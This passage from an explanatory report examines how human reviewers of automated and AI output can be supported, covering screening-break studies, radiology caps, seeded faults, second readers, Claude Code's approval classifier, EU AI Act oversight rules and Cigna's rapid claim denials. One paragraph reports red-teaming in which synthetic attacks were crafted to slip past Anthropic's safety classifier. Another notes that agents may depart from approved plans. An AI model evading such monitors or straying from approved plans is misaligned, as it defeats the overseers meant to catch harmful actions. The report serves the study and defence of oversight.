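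The supply of specialists could also shrink while demand for them grows. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that overseers need. Neely traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that better automation leaves operators with less practice for the moments when they must step in. Hiring fewer juniors could make this worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at Anthropic, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, while hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones. One company's hiring is weak evidence about the whole labour market, and experienced people may move in from elsewhere. But if other employers do the same, in ten years the industry will have fewer people who learned to judge code by writing it.

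## Which working practices and rules improve review?

An organisation that can't hire enough reviewers can still change how its reviewers work and what they are given to review. Most of these changes take reviewing time, so a change has to help reviewers catch enough extra faults to make up for the faults in items they no longer have time to check.

### Breaks and rotation

EU rules let airport security screeners examine X-ray images of baggage for at most 20 minutes at a stretch, after which they must take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. Taylor Phillips and colleagues mention a stricter rule in cervical screening, a break every 10 to 15 minutes. An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues that the airport limit was probably based on laboratory studies of vigilance. It does not come from research on baggage images, according to their 2023 paper, *Time on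 task and task load in visual inspection*.

In the four-month airport study mentioned earlier, Buser and colleagues compared sessions of about 20 minutes with sessions of up to an hour that screeners could end when they felt tired. They assigned screeners to the two groups at random and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions, 22 with the longer limit and 19 with the shorter one. Both groups worked in a room away from the checkpoint and had up to 20 seconds for each bag.

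| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| False threats caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

The results give little support to a strict 20-minute limit, but they don't show that an hour is safe. The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, and with so few screeners, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in catch rates runs from about five percentage points worse to four better. The study is also weaker evidence about self-regulation than its design suggests, because screeners gave a reason for ending 436 sessions early and only 129 of those reasons were their own.

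The catch rate in the longer sessions fell over time only when bags came through quickly. Buser and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners in that study handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues suggest sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. The 15 of their screeners who answered a survey considered about 32 minutes ideal on average.

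Longer sessions require fewer staff. If every session ends in a ten-minute break, keeping one position staffed takes 1.5 people with 20-minute sessions and 1.25 with 40-minute ones. Rotating reviewers to another task can take less staff time than giving them a break, because the other task needs doing anyway.

Breaks can also change a reviewer's decision threshold. English mammography readers began the working day by recalling about 5% of women for further tests. They recalled fewer as they read, but after a break of 20 minutes or more the rate rose to about 4.7%. Frequent compulsory breaks would therefore probably cause more false alarms in breast screening, with no clear gain in cancers found. Taylor Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the reader chooses, since self-paced readers kept their sensitivity. However, in a laboratory study that Buser and colleagues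 describe, screeners who worked for an hour without a break reported more distress, which is a reason for breaks apart from accuracy.

### Caps on volume and minimum times

American law limits the number of slides a cervical screener may examine in a day, but radiologists have only guidelines. Ivanovic and colleagues list two for CT and MRI. In 2012, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended no more than six examinations an hour, or two if they were complex. In 2022, the Japanese College of Radiology recommended no more than four. These limits allow at least ten minutes for an ordinary examination in Britain and 15 in Japan. The American College of Radiology has issued no equivalent.

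Britain has since dropped its hourly maximum. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) replaced the 2012 guidance with averages that a department can expect from a four-hour session. These include 16 CT scans of one body part (15 minutes each), six CT scans of four body parts (40 minutes each) or 80 plain X-rays (three minutes each). Managers may use the figures to plan staffing but not to set a minimum or maximum for individual radiologists. The College says that radiologists' natural speeds vary widely and have little to do with their accuracy, and that judging individuals by such figures has often been counterproductive.

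Records behind the new guidance, covering 187 radiologists in seven hospital trusts, suggest that pay can affect reading time as much as a cap would. A CT of one body part took an average of 15 minutes during normal hours and seven minutes when radiologists read scans in their own time for a fee per report. The fee-paid sessions probably had fewer interruptions. The records also don't include errors, so it's unclear whether the faster reports were worse. Still, an employer that caps volume but pays per item gives reviewers a reason to rush the items they're allowed.

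The main evidence for capping examinations per shift comes from Ivanovic and colleagues, who recommend a limit of between 19 and 26 for brain and spine specialists. They found 1.59 detected errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on busier shifts. If volume caused the whole difference, moving 1,000 examinations from busier shifts to quieter ones would prevent about one detected error and probably several undetected ones.

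Without more staff, however, a cap creates a backlog. Suppose ten radiologists each read 40 scans a day and their hospital limits them to 26. They would leave 140 scans unread every day, or 2,800 after 20 working days. Until someone reads those scans, the chance of catching a disease on them is zero. *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* cites research linking late or missing reports to inappropriate treatment and harm to patients. It adds that X-ray reports in South Africa take up to ten days and that most X-rays there never get a report.

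Sharing the work more evenly avoids this problem. If one radiologist reads 20 scans and another reads 80, they would be expected to make 0.27 errors between them, based on the error rates Ivanovic and colleagues found for shifts of those sizes. If each reads 50, the expected total falls 11% to 0.24, with the same staff and no backlog. This estimate again assumes that volume causes the errors. Ivanovic and colleagues report that their own department started by reducing its most extreme shifts without adding new shifts.

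A minimum time per item has better evidence, but most of it comes from the colonoscopy trials. A doctor who withdraws the camera slowly is still looking at the bowel, while a developer who must wait ten seconds before pressing "approve" can look at something else. Forced delays also helped little in the laboratory searches for rare targets.

### Seeded faults

Airports test their screeners with software that projects a stored picture of a weapon or another banned item onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and afterwards identifies it to the screener as fictional. In the study by Buser and colleagues, about 2.2% of images contained a projected item. The method gives screeners more to find, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, and it measures each person's sensitivity.

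Screeners differed widely in these measurements. Their catch rates averaged about 86%, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. In the statistical model for the group with longer sessions, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catches as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. Buser and colleagues therefore think airports may gain more by attending to individual differences than by controlling workload.

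Seeding also makes a decline in a reviewer's catch rate visible much sooner. A reviewer who judges 500 items a day, 2% of them seeded faults, sees 30 seeded faults in three days. About that many are needed for a roughly 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. If one item in 10,000 has a natural fault, 30 natural faults take 600 working days to appear, and someone else would have to find the ones the reviewer missed.

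A good score on seeded faults shows only that a reviewer can catch faults like those in the library. Taylor Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The screeners in Buser's study missed only about 14% of the projected threats. The two figures come from different tests, and the undercover testers may have hidden their weapons well, but the gap is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of security. Faults in AI output can also change with each new model, so a library would need regular updates.

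Someone has to remove the seeded faults afterwards. The airport in Buser's study rescreened every bag that had a false threat. A bug planted in a program becomes a real one if a reviewer misses it and nobody removes it. Permission prompts are easier to seed, because the software can display a dangerous command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining, but they did not test the idea. They warn that the practice is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that their jobs depend on catching the planted errors may also concentrate on finding those.

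### Second readers

A second reviewer can catch faults the first one missed, but helps less if both tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer working alone catches 70 of 100 faults.

| How the two reviewers work | Faults caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| Independently | 91 |
| Independently, but neither can recognise the same 20 faults | 79 |
| The second knows what the first passed, and catches only 40% of the faults among those items | 82 |

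In the first row, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 remaining faults, or 70%. That gain falls to 9 when the reviewers share blind spots, and to 12 when the second reviewer knows the first verdict. Hiding the first verdict takes almost no effort if the software allows it, but most centres in the English mammography trial had no system designed to do so.

Having a second reviewer read every item doubles the hours and produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound items and one flag is enough, the pair wrongly flags almost 10%. A third person can settle the disagreements, which adds about one reading for every ten items.

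The same hours could instead give one reviewer more time. In the simple model of search introduced earlier, one person searching for ten minutes catches as many faults as two people who search independently for five minutes each and have the same blind spots. The pair does better only if each can recognise faults that the other can't. For example, if each reviewer can recognise 80% of faults and finds 63% of those in five minutes, one reviewer catches 69% of all faults in ten minutes, while two with unrelated blind spots catch 76% in five minutes each. A second reviewer should therefore have different training or experience from the first.

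Two reviewers who rely on the same AI can catch fewer of its errors than one reviewer working without it. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, readers' median sensitivity to cancers that an AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If two readers' errors were independent, a pair would catch 92% of these cancers without the AI and 63% with it. The true figure for a pair using the AI is probably lower than 63%, because both readers are likely to be misled about the same cancers when the AI doesn't flag them. These figures cover only cancers the AI missed, so they don't imply that readers do better overall without it.

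A machine can itself be the second reader if the person judges first, as with the alerts in the German screening study.

### Changing what agents ask people to approve

Anthropic mainly tries to reduce careless approvals by asking users to approve fewer actions. Its classifier now decides on most actions, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so users mostly see prompts when something may already have gone wrong. A larger share of these prompts should be dangerous requests, which ought to make users more willing to refuse, but Anthropic doesn't report how often users catch the dangerous ones.

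The classifier is also never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. Either option takes more thought than clicking "yes", and the requirement resembles what Mitchell and colleagues call action gating, in which an agent can't continue a consequential course of action without explicit verification.

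Developers can use a filter's failures to improve it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got past its classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

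Removing prompts can shift review work to colleagues. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If their colleagues spend the same total time on code review, each pull request gets about 20% less review time.

People can also review a plan before the agent starts. One plan can replace dozens of prompts, but the agent may depart from the plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together. A reviewer could then spot a harmful combination of harmless-looking steps, but only after the agent has taken them, so the method suits work that the user can undo.

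People have tested some of these measures while reviewing AI output, whereas others are still proposals.

| Measure | Evidence from people reviewing AI | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | Blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, compared with 14% for people | Can misjudge what the user agreed to |
| Showing an action's overall effect | People stopped 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% with a short description | 17 more seconds per request and slightly more refusals of harmless ones |
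| Own answer before the AI's | Under time pressure, people followed 44% of faulty advice instead of 59% | 14 more seconds per puzzle |
| Users' own rules about when to ask | Fewer prompts, but no sign of more careful approvals | Users may relax after setting rules |
| Plans instead of commands | More rejections, but no measured catch rate | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Batch review | None for agents' actions | Comes too late for irreversible actions |
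| Breaks and rotation | None with known faults | Reviewing time |

The tested measures add seconds to each review, which matters if a person handles hundreds of items a day. Showing an action's effect would add 17 seconds per prompt, or about 28 minutes for 100 prompts. If a filter first reduced those prompts to five, it would add only 85 seconds. A company could therefore combine filtering with showing effects, although no experiment has measured how well people do with both.

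Mitchell and colleagues also propose that nobody should oversee output from which they benefit, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. A developer who approves an agent's commands to finish their own work would break the first rule. Having someone else approve the commands would take that person's time and often delay the work, so it makes most sense for actions that could do serious damage. The proposals may also be unpopular, since early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

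### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk AI, a category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary coding agents. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override or stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

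Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisations must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

The EU originally planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as lifts.

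Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per day. An employer could give a trained person full authority to stop a system and then assign them 2,000 decisions a day, or about 14 seconds each without breaks. The Act doesn't state that "necessary support" includes enough time, though a regulator might argue that it does. Lawmakers have set numerical limits for other reviewers, including baggage screeners in Europe and cervical screeners in the United States, but in both cases they had little evidence for the number they chose.

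The Act does require a form of second reading for one use. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who merely endorses the first verdict adds much less protection.

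### 1.2 seconds per decision

Even without a legal minimum, the time spent on decisions can become evidence of whether anyone reviewed them. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to flag claims whose tests and treatments didn't match those it considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on denying the flagged claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 5,000 hours it would have taken at one minute per claim.

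Patients in California sued Cigna later in 2023 and cited the same figure. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the process helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures and didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were denied could still have to pay the bill.

An average of 1.2 seconds is too short to open and read a patient's file, so the doctors can't have weighed most of these cases individually. The software's rules may still have been right about many of the denials. But if the rules were making the decisions, the doctors' signatures added almost no protection against the rules' mistakes.

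This inference is stronger than the one in the malpractice case about a scan read in six and a half minutes. A radiologist can examine a scan in that time, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns against using its averages in legal disputes. Very short times can rule out a real review. However, a reviewer may leave an item open while doing something else, so a long time can't prove that a review took place.

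Whether a review was too short depends on how much there was to read. A 200-word request takes about 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so a decision after five seconds would be suspicious. A user can read a one-line command in a second or two, so a fast approval is much weaker evidence of neglect in that case.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for patterns instead of applying a fixed limit. One warning sign is that review times get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another is that reviewers spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones. Both patterns can have innocent explanations, such as growing skill, and seeded faults could help tell skill from neglect. Review times become less informative once reviewers know their employer checks them, because reviewers can easily leave an item open for longer without reading it.
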